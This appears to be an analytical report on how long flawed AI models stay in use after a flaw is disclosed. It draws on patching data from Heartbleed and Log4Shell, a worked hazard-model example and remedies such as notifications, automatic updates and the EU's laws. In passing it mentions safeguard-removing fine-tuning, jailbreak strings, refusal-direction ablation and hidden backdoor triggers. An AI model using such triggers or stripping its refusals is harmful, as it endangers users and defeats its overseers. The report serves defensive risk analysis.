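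Keeping dangerous material out of the training data looks more promising. *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* (UK AI Security Institute, 2025) reports that the institute, working with two partners, found this could be over ten times more effective against hostile fine-tuning than defences added later. However, Casper and colleagues cite a test in which filtering the data did little for OpenAI's gpt-oss.

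Filtering also comes too late for a model that already exists. Mcmurchie (2026) argues in *You can't patch yesterday's AI* that safety improvements in general don't reach earlier models. In the hazard formula, better training data raises q, because people who replace the old model are more likely to get a sound one, but c stays at zero. If no maker has solved the problem, q is zero too, and flawed copies disappear only when their owners switch them off. In that case, an estimate based on a software curve is too short by at least the time it takes to find a fix.

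### Hosted models and the software of 2014

A company that hosts its own model can repair it directly, whereas OpenSSL's maintainers could not patch the servers that used their library. Casper and colleagues point out that OpenAI could roll back its sycophantic GPT-4o update but could not have done the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model downloaded more than three million times a month.

A provider can also withdraw a model that it can't fix. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, reports that the US Commerce Department told Anthropic on 12 June 2026 that it needed a licence to give foreigners access to Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide. It did this for a legal reason, but a provider could do the same with a flawed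 model.

Pinned model snapshots miss corrections, but they at least have a retirement date, which nobody could set for OpenSSL. Central control can also spread a new fault as fast as a repair. It did so with the GPT-4o update, though OpenAI then used the same control to remove the fault.

A harder objection to answer is that a fix depends on the provider noticing the flaw and choosing to act. Outsiders can test a hosted model by sending it requests, and Casper and colleagues credit external evaluation with identifying GPT-4o's sycophancy. But outsiders would have much more trouble finding a hidden trigger, since they can't examine the weights. Still, once a flaw is known and the provider accepts that it needs fixing, a hosted model is easier to repair than the software of 2014 was.

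### How permanent an open release is

The case against open release, when it comes to repair, is that nobody can undo it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that existing copies can't all be rolled back and that makers can't guarantee users will adopt an update. Tse and colleagues agree, even though Z.ai, a leading maker of open-weight models, helped write their framework.

The maker does have some influence. The UK AI Security Institute notes that stopping downloads can slow a model's spread and offering a safer replacement can make the old model obsolete sooner. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, removing a model from the main download sites is a significant barrier for many casual misusers, but not for motivated ones.

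An old copy of Log4j mainly endangers its owner and the owner's customers, so the owner has a reason to replace it, whereas the owner of a model with its safeguards removed may want to keep it. Defenders of open release could argue that open-source software is just as hard to recall, and that hardly anyone thinks Apache should have kept Log4j's code secret even though people still download vulnerable versions. The difference in owners' incentives weakens that comparison.

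A better defence is that one more copy of a dangerous ability adds little risk if people can already get it elsewhere. The AI company Thinking Machines relied on this argument when it released its open-weight model Inkling. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* reports that the company fine-tuned versions of Inkling to comply with harmful requests, found them no more capable in dangerous fields than existing open models, and concluded that a release was unlikely to add material risk. Casper and colleagues accept that nobody yet knows how much risk open models add to that from closed ones.

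Tse and colleagues reply that many small increases in risk can add up to a large one, even if each release looks acceptable by itself. That seems right, and it means a maker shouldn't compare its model only with whatever came out the month before. But the argument concerns how much harm a surviving copy does, not how long it survives.

"Permanent" is therefore a fair description of a dangerous ability that somebody wants, but it is too strong for an accidental fault, because most owners don't want to keep the fault and many will lose it when they change models.

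### Whether outsiders repair open models sooner

In *When Guardrails Go Wrong* (2026), Andrew Ng argues that openness "casts sunlight on technology and ultimately makes it safer". His example is an AI agent's break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff tried to analyse the attack with hosted models, but the models' safety filters blocked the material. They then ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on their own machines and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a job that would usually have taken days.

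This is good evidence that defenders benefit from having an open model, but they repaired a computer network, not a model, so it doesn't show that people repair flaws in open models faster. Hugging Face also wrote that its experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

Thinking Machines has better evidence. It argues that we understand several weaknesses in models only because researchers could study open weights directly. Researchers have found that certain strings of characters can make a model answer requests it would otherwise refuse, that removing a single direction in its internal activity can switch off refusals, and that the training behind refusals mainly affects the first few words of an answer. The UK AI Security Institute, which takes the risks seriously, calls open-weight systems "the lifeblood of open research and innovation".

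Finding a weakness is different from fixing it. None of those three discoveries has led to refusals that a determined owner can't remove, and Thinking Machines itself doesn't treat refusals as a lasting safeguard. But outsiders have produced some repairs. The methods for removing triggers and restoring refusals in fine-tuned models came largely from experiments on Llama, Qwen and other open-weight models, and their inventors didn't need help from the models' makers.

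Another reply is that weights reveal much less than source code. Nobody can read a model's training data from its weights the way a programmer can read the faulty line in OpenSSL, and Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* warns that an open-weight release can leave the data and development history opaque. Some advocates of openness would release more for this reason. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains a widely used definition of open source, titled a 2026 piece *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better*.

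Publishing a model does not guarantee that anyone will examine it properly. Heartbleed was in public code for about two years before anyone reported it. Casper and colleagues looked at ten of the most downloaded open-weight models of 2025 and found that only the maker of gpt-oss had reported testing what happens when people tamper with its model. They also found that some major makers put legal or technical obstacles in the way of outside safety testing. Tse and colleagues accept that people may find and patch faults sooner in open models, but only if they have the skills and coordination to act on what they find.

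Open release probably helps people find some faults sooner. An estimate that starts at disclosure leaves out this benefit, so it understates the value of openness. It does include the benefit of an earlier fix if outsiders publish one, since c can then rise above zero sooner. Neither benefit affects the copies that people keep on purpose.

### Corrections to apply

The same flaw can belong in two rows of the table. The tutoring company has the chemistry-exam flaw by accident, while the poisoner wants it as a capability, so an estimate should treat their copies separately. "Copied" covers both self-hosted copies and derivatives.

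| Kind of flaw | Fix | Where it runs | Correction to the software curve | Without it, the estimate is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental | Available | Hosted | End exposure when the provider updates the alias or retires the snapshot | Usually too long |
| Accidental | Available | Copied | Add q · r for replacement, and D days for owners who test first | Too long or too short, depending on which effect is larger |
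| Accidental | None | Hosted | Set c to zero until the provider finds a fix or withdraws the model | Too short, unless the provider acts quickly |
| Accidental | None | Copied | Set c to zero and keep only q · r and d | Too short |
| Wanted capability | Available or not | Hosted | Count exposure until the provider has corrected or withdrawn every version that has it | Too long, if the provider acts quickly |
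| Wanted capability | Available or not | Copied | Give deliberate keepers a repair rate of zero | Much too short |

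## Building the estimate: a worked example

A single half-life can't describe a model whose users get it by several routes. Some of them will have the fix within a week and others may never install it. The estimate therefore gives each route its own curve and adds the curves up in proportion to use:

F(t) = Σ wᵢSᵢ(t)

F(t) is the share of the model's use that flawed copies still serve t days after disclosure. The weight wᵢ is route i's share of all use on the day of disclosure, so the weights sum to 1. Sᵢ(t) is the patch-adoption curve for route i. If 60% of use is on a route where half the copies are still flawed, and the provider has repaired everything on the other route, F is 0.6 × 0.5, or 30%.

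The weights stay at their day-0 values, so that new customers who start on a corrected version don't count as repairs.

### Where the weights could come from

A provider can work out the alias and pinned weights from its own logs, because each request specifies the version. Nobody has logs like that for self-hosted copies, and neither download counts nor internet scans can replace them.

The best public data on which models people use comes from the model marketplace OpenRouter. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed its records of more than 100 trillion tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write. Open-weight models handled about 30% of the tokens by late 2025. They averaged nearer 27% over the whole year, split almost evenly between Chinese models and those from elsewhere.

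OpenRouter passes each request to a company that runs the model, so the open models in that 30% are hosted. Its data doesn't include copies that people run for themselves, so the 30% shouldn't be used as the self-hosted weight. A company running an open model can replace the weights for all its customers at once, much as a few hosting companies did with Heartbleed. The model's maker can't force it to, so an estimate should list the big hosts separately and guess a date for each.

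The 30% is also a share of the whole market, but the formula requires the shares for one model. A closed model has no self-hosted copies unless someone steals the weights, while nearly all use of an open-weight model could be on other people's machines.

OpenRouter's customers are unusual too. More than half of the open-model use was roleplay and storytelling, and 83% of all tokens were in English. The subject labels come from an automatic classifier run on about 0.25% of prompts. Aubakirova and colleagues call the platform a "representative lens" on how people use these models, but acknowledge that it leaves out enterprise use and closed internal systems. A flawed model would probably stay in use longest there, so the data is a poor guide to the weight that matters most in the long run.

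The weights below are therefore invented.

### An invented flaw

Suppose a company hosts a chat model and also publishes its weights. Users discover that the model sometimes misplaces the decimal point when it converts a medicine's dose between units. Nobody wants this behaviour, and the company can correct it with a little extra training.

| Route | Share of use | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Alias | 55% | Flawed until the company moves the alias to a corrected version on day 7 |
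| Pinned snapshot | 20% | Flawed until the company shuts the snapshot down on day 74 |
| Self-hosted | 25% | Follows the Weibull curve fitted to Log4Shell |

OpenAI needed about two days to remove its sycophantic GPT-4o update, but it had a good earlier version to go back to. A week allows for some training and testing. Day 74 comes from adding 14 days to decide on a shutdown and 60 days' notice, Anthropic's usual minimum.

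The example assumes the whole pinned share stays flawed until the shutdown, which is slightly pessimistic. Kim estimated that 11% of migrations from Anthropic's retired models came before the shutdown date. If 11% of the pinned use migrated early in this example, the total would be about two percentage points lower just before day 74. But most people wait. Across all the retirements Kim could time, the median migration came 158 days after the announcement.

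The self-hosted curve is the shakiest assumption. Repair could be faster than Log4Shell's because owners of unmodified copies can install corrected weights directly, or slower because the owners of the Ollama servers almost never upgraded. The 25% also includes derivatives for now, and the curve starts on day 0 even though the corrected weights may not be out until day 7. Starting it a week later would add nearly four points on day 7, but less than one point from day 30 on.

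For day 30, the calculation goes like this:

- Alias: 0.55 × 0 = 0
- Pinned: 0.20 × 1 = 0.20
- Self-hosted: (30/795)^0.387 = 0.281, and exp(−0.281) = 0.755, so 0.25 × 0.755 = 0.189

The total is 0.389, or about 39%. The other dates work the same way.

| Day | Alias | Pinned | Self-hosted | Total still flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | 20% | 25% | 100% |
| 7 | 0 | 20% | 21% | 41% |
| 30 | 0 | 20% | 19% | 39% |
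| 74 | 0 | 0 | 17% | 17% |
| 90 | 0 | 0 | 16% | 16% |
| 365 | 0 | 0 | 12% | 12% |
| 730 | 0 | 0 | 9.5% | 9.5% |

The half-life of the total is seven days, but that figure is nearly useless because it depends entirely on when the company moves the alias. The flawed share then takes about 21 months to fall to 10%, and on the same curve it would take another five or six years to reach 5%.

The exposure is the total area under the routes' curves. Over the first year, it equals 73 days of the model's full use. The alias accounts for four of those days, the pinned snapshot for 15 and the self-hosted copies for 54. The self-hosted copies therefore account for about three-quarters of the exposure, though they make up only a quarter of the use.

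If the company had never published the weights and the ratio of alias to pinned use were the same, 27% of use would still be flawed on day 30 and none from day 74 onward.

### Changing one assumption at a time

Each row changes one thing and leaves the rest of the example alone.

| Change | Day 30 | Day 90 | One year | Two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 16% | 12% | 9.5% |
| No fix exists until day 45 | 100% | 18% | 12% | 10% |
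| Snapshot shut down on day 14, without notice | 19% | 16% | 12% | 9.5% |
| One year's notice | 39% | up to 36% | up to 32% | 9.5% |
| Self-hosted copies follow Heartbleed | 29% | 7% | 7% | 7% |
| Nobody repairs a self-hosted copy | 45% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Two-fifths of self-hosted use is on derivatives that nobody repairs | 41% | 20% | 17% | 16% |
| Owners also replace self-hosted models, half of them within 600 days | 38% | 15% | 8% | 4% |

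**One year's notice** moves the shutdown to day 379, which makes the day-90 figure 0.20 + 0.25 × 0.65, or 36%. This is an upper bound because it assumes no pinned customer leaves early, and many would with a year to plan. Only about 13% of migrations from OpenAI's Assistants API came after its shutdown. If 13% of the pinned use remained at the one-year mark, the total at that point would be about 15% instead of 32%.

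In OpenRouter's data, customers also appear to leave models over time. Aubakirova and colleagues tracked users from the month they first used a model. Two groups were unusually loyal, those who started on Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025 and those who started on Gemini 2.5 Pro that June, yet only about 40% of each group were still using the model five months later. Many of these users were presumably trying a model out, so a company with a finished product on a pinned snapshot would leave more slowly. Some users of DeepSeek's models left and came back a month or two later. If a model had a flaw, users who returned this way would be exposed to it again.

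**A Heartbleed-like curve** uses the record for popular websites. The share that was vulnerable fell from 11.5% at the first scan to 3.1% eight weeks later, so 27% of the vulnerable sites were left. Multiplying that by the self-hosted weight of 0.25 gives about 7%. The table holds the curve flat after eight weeks, which is probably too pessimistic, since Knownsec's count of vulnerable web servers had fallen to 11% of its early level after a year. Using 11% would put the total just under 3%. The 27% also leaves out sites patched in the two days before the first scan. Counted from disclosure, between 6% and 13% of the vulnerable sites were left after eight weeks, and the day-90 total would be between 1% and 3%.

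That's a very favourable assumption for AI models, though. The websites had attentive owners and a patch that changed nothing their visitors could see.

**No self-hosted repair** is nearly what Xu and colleagues observed for exposed Ollama servers, although it looks extreme. The extremes may be more realistic than the middle. *Mitigating Persistence of Open-Source Vulnerabilities in Maven Ecosystem* found that the half-lives of Java flaws bunched at both ends of the range. Downstream developers tended either to remove a flaw early or to leave it in most libraries until the data ended. Someone planning for a real flaw should probably run the estimate twice, once with a fast repair curve and once with no repair, and treat the Log4Shell result as a midpoint that may not describe any actual outcome.

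The last row adds replacement to the Log4Shell curve and assumes that every new model is free of the flaw. This doesn't count replacement twice, because hardly any of the libraries behind that curve replaced Log4j with something else.

### Which input matters when

The estimate for the first days depends almost entirely on how soon a fix exists. More than half of the use goes through the alias, so each day's delay there affects the estimate more than anything that happens on the other routes.

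Once the alias is fixed, the length of notice the company gives before shutting down the snapshot matters most. The snapshot adds up to 20 percentage points to the total until it is shut down, and the company alone chooses that date. On day 90, the total is 20 points higher with a year's notice than with 60 days', while replacing the Log4Shell curve with either of the more extreme ones moves the total up or down by about nine points. The company could also remove the 20 points on day 14 if it were willing to break its customers' products.

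After the shutdown, notice length no longer affects the estimate, which is then the self-hosted weight multiplied by the self-hosted curve. Both are poorly known, and an error in the weight changes the result in proportion. If half of the use were self-hosted instead of a quarter, the flawed share at one year would be 24% instead of 12%.

Another problem with the self-hosted term probably makes the estimate too high. The Log4Shell curve counts each library equally, but F(t) is supposed to measure use. On the Lightning network, the affected nodes held less than half the capacity expected from their number. If neglected copies of a model accounted for a similarly small share of use, the 12% at one year would be about 5%. No one has measured this for models.

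At ten years, the choice of curve matters more than any other assumption. The total is 4% with the Weibull curve and 12% with the curve in which 49% of copies never get the fix. The Log4Shell data aren't enough to distinguish the two curves.

Changing one assumption at a time also doesn't show what happens if several turn out worse than expected together. With a year's notice and no self-hosted repair, up to 45% of use would still be flawed on day 90 and for the rest of the year.

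### How much time there is before harm

Google's security business Mandiant publishes the best-known figure for how fast attackers move. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) estimates that the average time to exploit a flaw in 2025 was minus seven days, or a week before the patch. The average was 63 days after the patch in 2018 and one day before it in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

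Taken at face value, this makes the estimate pointless. If attacks start a week before the fix, 100% of use is still on the flawed model when they begin, and it hardly matters whether that model's share on day 90 is 7% or 25%.

But the average covers only flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. It measures the time from the patch's release to the first known attack, so it is negative for a flaw attacked before its patch. A few very early attacks can lower the average a lot. If attackers exploit one flaw 58 days before its patch and three others ten days after theirs, the average is minus seven days, even though the patch came first in three of the four cases. Czarniak (2026), in *Demystifying AI Exploits*, takes the figure to mean that attackers often exploit flaws a week before a patch exists, but an average can't show how often that happens.

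Still, attacks before the patch are common among exploited flaws. Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* reports that attackers exploited 97 of the 138 flaws in Mandiant's 2023 sample before a patch was available. Most of the other 41 were likely to be exploited within a month of the patch, and nearly all were within six months. The absolute numbers are small, though. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) counted 90 flaws that attackers exploited before a patch in 2025, across all the software that Google's threat researchers track.

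The security company VulnCheck counts more flaws and finds a longer delay before exploitation. Its *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) covers 495 flaws for which evidence of exploitation first appeared in the first half of 2026. The median time from a flaw's entry in the public catalogue to that first evidence was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025.

| First evidence of exploitation | Share of exploited flaws | Use still flawed in the example |
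|---|---|---|
| By the day of publication | 23% | 100% |
| Days 1 to 31 | 15% | 98% falling to 39% |
| Days 32 to 365 | 32% | 39% falling to 12% |
| After a year | 30% | under 12% |

In the last column, publication is day 0 of the worked example. By the 80-day median, the company would have shut the snapshot down six days earlier, leaving 17% of use still flawed. With a year's notice, up to 37% would still be flawed. So a 60-day notice period would have just about worked for a typical exploited flaw in VulnCheck's list.

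Mandiant's figure and VulnCheck's are compatible, because Mandiant's is an average counted from the patch and VulnCheck's is a median counted from publication. VulnCheck also includes old flaws that attackers have only recently started exploiting, some published more than four years ago, and these make the median later. It records the date of the first evidence of an attack, so the attack itself may have come earlier.

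Most published flaws never appear in either dataset. The number of newly exploited flaws in VulnCheck's list equalled about 1.4% of the number published in the same half-year. This ratio of two counts isn't the chance that any given flaw will be exploited, but it suggests that most flaws are never attacked.

It's unclear how well this carries over to models. The list includes 28 flaws in AI products, such as Ollama and the agent-building tool Langflow, but VulnCheck describes these as tools for building, connecting and running models. VulnCheck has no comparable record of flaws in the weights.

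Attackers would probably exploit some model flaws sooner than most software flaws. Once a hidden trigger phrase is public, for example, using it is about as simple as an attack can get. According to Help Net Security, Mandiant found that the difficulty of an attack predicts its timing better than media coverage does. Attackers soon exploited a simple flaw in a payments plugin for WordPress, but took much longer to exploit a widely reported flaw in Fortinet's firewalls, where they had to get past several layers of protection.

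The medicine flaw does harm without an attacker, whenever someone asks for a conversion and trusts the answer, and it did so before anyone reported it. There is therefore no deadline by which a fix would prevent all the harm. The area under the curve is the better measure, because each day the flaw is removed sooner reduces the harm.

### When a small share is enough

Whether 9.5% is a reassuring number depends on how harm relates to use.

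For the medicine flaw, harm is roughly proportional to the share of requests that flawed copies still handle. Suppose people ask the model for 100,000 conversions a day and it gets one in 1,000 wrong. That is 100 wrong doses a day at disclosure, 16 on day 90 and nine or ten after two years. The company has prevented most of the harm even though thousands of copies may never change.

Making harm proportional to use still assumes that the remaining copies are typical. If the self-hosted use includes hospital systems that pass doses on without a pharmacist's check, while most alias users are students doing homework, the last 9.5% of use could cause more injuries than the first 55% did. Security teams account for such differences when they decide what to patch first. Czarniak gives a sample formula for a machine's risk score that weights the flaw's technical severity at 20%, what the machine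 holds and who can reach it at 40%, and the likelihood of attack at 40%. Suppose a flaw scores 90 out of 100 for severity and attackers are already using it. A machine that faces the internet and holds customer data scores 0.2 × 90 + 0.4 × 100 + 0.4 × 100 = 98. An internal machine with no sensitive data scores 25 instead of 100 on the second term, for a total of 68.

The formula is meant for ranking repairs. An estimate of harm should multiply use, fault rate and damage per fault, because a copy that nobody queries does no damage, however severe its flaw.

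When an attacker has to search for companies with a flaw, the risk does not fall in proportion to the number of companies that have it. Suppose a hidden trigger makes a model write insecure code, and an attacker tries it on one company after another without knowing which of them run the flawed version. If 9.5% of companies do, the attacker needs about ten or eleven attempts on average to find one. The chance of at least one success in twenty attempts is 1 − 0.905²⁰, or 86%. Cutting the flawed share by nine-tenths makes each company much safer, but the attacker's search only takes about ten times longer, which may be a few minutes if a script makes the attempts.

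For the model that explains poisons, a poisoner who has downloaded the weights doesn't even need to search for a copy. The total could fall from 9.5% to 0.1% without making that person's task any harder. In such a case, all that matters is whether the person can still use any copy, so F(t) is the wrong thing to calculate.

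## What shortens the tail

In the worked example, every copy still flawed after a year is run by its owner, who hasn't repaired it. Researchers have tried several ways to speed up such repairs in ordinary software, and good measurements exist for some of them.

### Emailing the owners of Heartbleed servers

Three weeks after Heartbleed became public, Durumeric and colleagues began emailing the operators of servers that were still vulnerable. They left out embedded devices and about 60,000 servers whose listed contacts didn't manage them. For the other 150,000 or so, they looked up the address each network publishes for abuse reports and found 4,648 contacts.

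The researchers split the contacts into two groups at random. The first group got an email on 28 April with a list of its vulnerable servers and a link to a repair guide. The second got the same email on 7 May, so until then it served as a control group.

| | Emailed on 28 April | Not yet emailed |
|---|---|---|
| Had begun patching after one day | 20.6% | 10.8% |
| Had begun patching after eight days | 39.5% | 26.8% |

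The often-quoted 47% increase in patching is the relative difference between the two figures in the last row. In absolute terms, about 13 more contacts in every 100 had begun to patch. The second group caught up after receiving its own email, and both groups reached about 57% within a couple of weeks.

Because the groups were random, the emails almost certainly caused the difference. But a contact counted as patching if it fixed a single server on its list, and the average list had more than 30. *Vulnerability Disclosure or Notification?* (Chen and van der Ham-de Vos, 2025) reviews such campaigns and wrongly gives the result as 57% of vulnerable hosts patched, when the 57% refers to contacts.

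The control group also lasted only nine days, so the experiment can't separate a steeper curve from a lower plateau. Some operators may have patched a week or two sooner than they would have anyway, which would steepen the curve without lowering the plateau.

### What later campaigns achieved

Most email campaigns since then have had modest results. The rates below come from the review by Chen and van der Ham-de Vos. They include owners who would have acted without a message, and the studies didn't all define a repair the same way.

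| Problem | How the owners heard | Fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Misconfigured servers for smart devices | Email to the network's listed contact | 2% |
| Flaws in WordPress sites | Email | 26% |
| A privacy fault on websites | Email | 34% |
| The same privacy fault | Letter | 76% |
| Unsafe services on home connections | Email from the internet provider | 75% |
| The same unsafe services | The provider restricted the connection | 87% |

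The reviewers say the main difficulty is finding the right contact, and the table is consistent with that. Internet providers know who their customers are, and the researchers who sent the letters had looked up each address by hand.

Li (2019), in *Remedying Security Concerns at an Internet Scale*, ran a larger controlled test covering exposed industrial equipment, inconsistent firewalls and servers that attackers could use to flood others with traffic. The best method, a detailed email directly to the network's contact, persuaded an extra 11% of contacts to act. Most contacts still did nothing, those who acted often fixed only some of their machines, and a second email made no difference. The 11% gain is close to the 13 points for Heartbleed, which suggests that emails to operators work even when the flaw isn't famous.

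A German study, *Snail Mail Beats Email Any Day* (Maass, Clement and Hollick, 2021), had much better results. The researchers wrote to 1,055 operators whose websites exposed private files or technical details, and did not contact 304 others. After a month, 48.9% of the operators they wrote to had fixed every fault on all their sites, compared with 4.3% of the others. The rate was 59% for operators who were sent letters and 40% for those who were sent emails. Sending 500 letters cost about €400.

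The conditions were favourable because German law makes website operators publish a postal address, and most repairs only involved deleting or hiding a file, which couldn't break anything else. Letters that described a possible attack worked less well than letters that didn't (52% against 64%), and the researchers could only guess why.

Contact details that owners have supplied themselves help too. Li also studied 760,935 cases in which attackers had taken over websites. Owners cleaned up 43% of the sites when the only notice was a warning in Google's search results, and over 75% when Google could message an owner who had registered with its service for webmasters. But only a fifth to a third of the cases involved a registered owner, and people who register are probably more attentive to begin with.

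The evidence for reporting flaws through national computer emergency teams is mixed. Li got better results by contacting operators directly. *Don't Get Hijacked* (2024) reports that after three campaigns, one of which reached 168 national teams, owners had fixed 98% of the domains and 54% of the name servers with a certain flaw. Those figures include repairs that would have happened without any campaign.

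### Whom a model's maker could tell

A provider that hosts a model can email its customers, but getting them to act is difficult. Longer notice may help, though the evidence comes mainly from one unusual model retirement. The maker of an open-weight model has no customer list, and Casper and colleagues describe the spread and use of such models as hard to track.

Researchers could scan for exposed Ollama servers, record which models they hold and email the network operators, much as the Heartbleed team did. This wouldn't reach copies on private networks. A model's maker could also invite people to leave a contact address when they download it, similar to Google's register of webmasters, but this would miss anyone who got the file from somebody else.

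In the worked example, the flawed share of use after a year is 12%. If a notice reached the owners of half the copies still flawed, and everyone who acted on it repaired all their copies, the 11% effect that Li measured would reduce that share to 11.3%. The German study's effect, about 45 percentage points, would reduce it to 9.3%. The smaller improvement is more likely, because replacing a model takes more work than deleting a file.

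### Fixes that install themselves

Automatic updating removes the need to find owners and persuade them to patch. According to eWeek's *‘Patch Wave’ Warning* (2026), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre recommends automatic updating wherever possible and advises replacing old systems that can't receive patches.

Most Java projects can't update automatically because they name exact versions of their libraries. *Mitigating Persistence of Open-Source Vulnerabilities in Maven Ecosystem* presents a tool called Ranger that changes an exact version into a safe range. It works in four steps:

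1. List the library's other versions and discard any that would bring in more known flaws than the current one.
2. Work out which of the library's functions changed incompatibly in each remaining version.
3. Discard a version if the project calls any of those functions.
4. Run the project's own tests and discard any version that fails.

The researchers simulated what would have happened if developers had adopted Ranger's version ranges when Log4Shell became public. They started with the libraries that used Log4j directly and worked through ten levels of dependents. Ranger found a safe range in 3,109 of 4,110 attempts (76%), and this removed the flaw from 10,678 of 11,822 affected library versions (90%). Repairing only the direct users would have removed it from 46%.

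The second percentage is higher than the first because each successful range repairs everything that depends on it. But the 90% figure is calculated as if every developer accepted the tool's suggestion at once, which nobody has observed.

Ranger did less well on real projects. The researchers tried it on 252 GitHub projects that still contained a vulnerable Log4j and that they could build and test. It found a safe range for 160 of them (63%). After checking the failures by hand, they concluded that no tool could have managed more than 171, which means about a third of the projects had no safe automatic update.

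A model has no equivalent of steps 2 and 3. Ranger can show that a project never calls the functions that changed, so the update can't affect the project through them. With a model, any change to the weights could alter any answer. Even for libraries, 19 of the 179 ranges that had passed the earlier checks failed the project's tests.

Everything would therefore depend on step 4, but few developers in Kim's study mentioned any tests. Testing a model also requires many prompts and a reliable way to judge its outputs.

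It makes sense to update a program such as Ollama automatically, but to be more careful with weights. The owner's system could download a corrected model, run the owner's tests, switch only if the model passes, and keep the old version in case of trouble. If this worked for 63% of self-hosted copies and the rest followed the Log4Shell curve, the flawed share in the worked example would be about 4% after a year instead of 12%. That is a much bigger improvement than notices are likely to bring, but it depends on owners writing good tests in advance.

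### Inventories

A software bill of materials is a searchable list of a product's components and their versions. When someone discloses a flaw in Log4j, a company with these lists can look up which of its products contain Log4j. An AI version also lists the models a product uses and can record what each was made from and trained on. CycloneDX and SPDX, two widely used formats for these lists, both cover AI models.

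None of the repair studies discussed so far compared owners who had an inventory with owners who didn't, so we can only infer how an inventory affects repair. The best argument for having one is how long people spent looking for Log4j. A good inventory might also have helped the operators who missed some of their servers vulnerable to Heartbleed, though not those who didn't control the servers.

Java build files show how easily developers overlook flaws when they check by hand. *Mitigating Persistence of Open-Source Vulnerabilities in Maven Ecosystem* examined 295,951 files in which developers had chosen their own version of a library with known flaws. This choice avoided at least one flaw in 87% of the files, but avoided all of them in only 14%. A program that compared an inventory of libraries with a catalogue of known flaws would have found the remaining flaws.

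Checking an inventory against known flaws is less reliable for models, because flaws in weights have no standard catalogue and the record of which model a derivative came from depends on whoever uploaded it. Even so, an inventory would help a company find every product in which it uses a particular model. The company would still have to wait for a corrected version and then test it.

### Removing the download

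Microsoft researchers published the weights of WizardLM-2 in April 2024 and took them down about a day later because they had skipped a required test for toxic output. By then people had downloaded the model, and some put copies back online, including on Hugging Face.

Taking down a page leaves existing copies in place but reduces the number of new ones. This helps because new installations of old versions are part of the problem, as they were with Ollama.

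Software repositories usually leave flawed versions available because removing one would break every project that still depends on it, so people can still download vulnerable copies of Log4j. A gentler measure than removal is to put a warning on the old file and make the corrected one the default. This wouldn't deter anyone who wants the flaw, but it might steer people who are following old instructions to the corrected version.

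### Passing reports on

Chen and van der Ham-de Vos distinguish disclosure, in which the finder of a new flaw tells the maker, from notification, in which someone tells the people who still run the flawed version. Schemes for reporting flaws in general-purpose AI are mostly for disclosure. A user or researcher reports a flaw to the company, and the company decides what to do. *FLARE-AI* found that the company doesn't by default pass the report to anyone else.

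Proposed improvements include a standard report form, legal protection for researchers who test models in good faith, and a shared centre that would forward each report to every affected company. Software already has coordinators of this kind. In 2017, researchers who had found a flaw in Wi-Fi encryption began with at least six affected vendors. The number rose to 84 after the American coordination centre CERT/CC took over, according to Chen and van der Ham-de Vos. A jailbreak that works on many models would benefit from the same coordination.

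Even a coordination centre would mainly help makers learn of flaws, and their customers might still hear nothing. To act on a report, customers have to know that the fix concerns safety, and a maker that fixes a flaw silently doesn't tell them. They also need an identifier to search for, and Bleeding Llama had none for two months. A scheme that gave flaws in weights public identifiers and listed the affected versions and known derivatives would shorten the tail more than another form for reporting flaws to makers.

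### What EU law requires

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act applies to hardware and software products sold in the EU. The duties below come from the Act's text on EUR-Lex, and the dates come from the law firm Jones Day (2026).

| What the manufacturer must do | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw, give details within 72 hours, and send a final report within 14 days of a fix | 11 September 2026 |
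| Tell affected users about that flaw and, where necessary, how to protect themselves | 11 September 2026 |
| Handle flaws in the product and its components for a support period, normally at least five years | 11 December 2027 |
| Report a flaw found in a component to whoever maintains it, and share any fix | 11 December 2027 |
| Correct, withdraw or recall a product that doesn't meet the Act's security requirements | 11 December 2027 |

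The first two duties also cover products that were already on the market. The second is a legal duty to notify, which the AI reporting schemes lack. But it begins only when the manufacturer learns that someone is exploiting the flaw, which never happens with most published flaws.

The duty to handle flaws in components could do more to shorten the tail, because it falls on the companies downstream. From December 2027, a company that sells software containing a flawed library will have to deal with the flaw even if its customers never complain. The company may fix only its newest version if users of older ones can move to it without paying for the upgrade or for changes to their systems.

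The Act is a poor fit for models, though. It concerns security, so it wouldn't cover the model that misplaces decimal points in medicine doses. It is also written for products that manufacturers place on the market, so it may not cover a hosted model that customers only access over the internet. A program sold with a model inside it should count as a product, but it is unclear whether a file of weights alone does. Organisations that look after open-source software without selling it have lighter duties. They must report exploited flaws only to the extent that they are involved in developing the product, according to ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), a factsheet from the EU's cybersecurity agency.

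The EU's AI Act covers models directly. Since 2 August 2025, makers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", in practice the most powerful ones, have had to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the EU's AI Office. These reports don't go to the people running copies of the model. Once the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems apply, providers will have to correct, withdraw, disable or recall any such system that breaks the rules, and inform the organisations using it.

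The AI Act also requires providers of general-purpose models to keep information about a model's abilities and limits up to date for companies that build on it, which could alert those companies to a flaw. But free and open-source models are exempt unless they pose a systemic risk, so the exemption covers many of the models whose makers have no other way to reach their users. EUbusiness reports that the Commission's guidelines clarify the conditions for such exemptions.

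Neither law does much about copies that nobody sells. A hospital that downloads a model and builds a system for its own staff isn't placing a product on the market, so a manufacturer's duties probably don't apply to it. The same is true of a hobbyist with an old Ollama server, and of someone who keeps a model because it explains things that other models won't.
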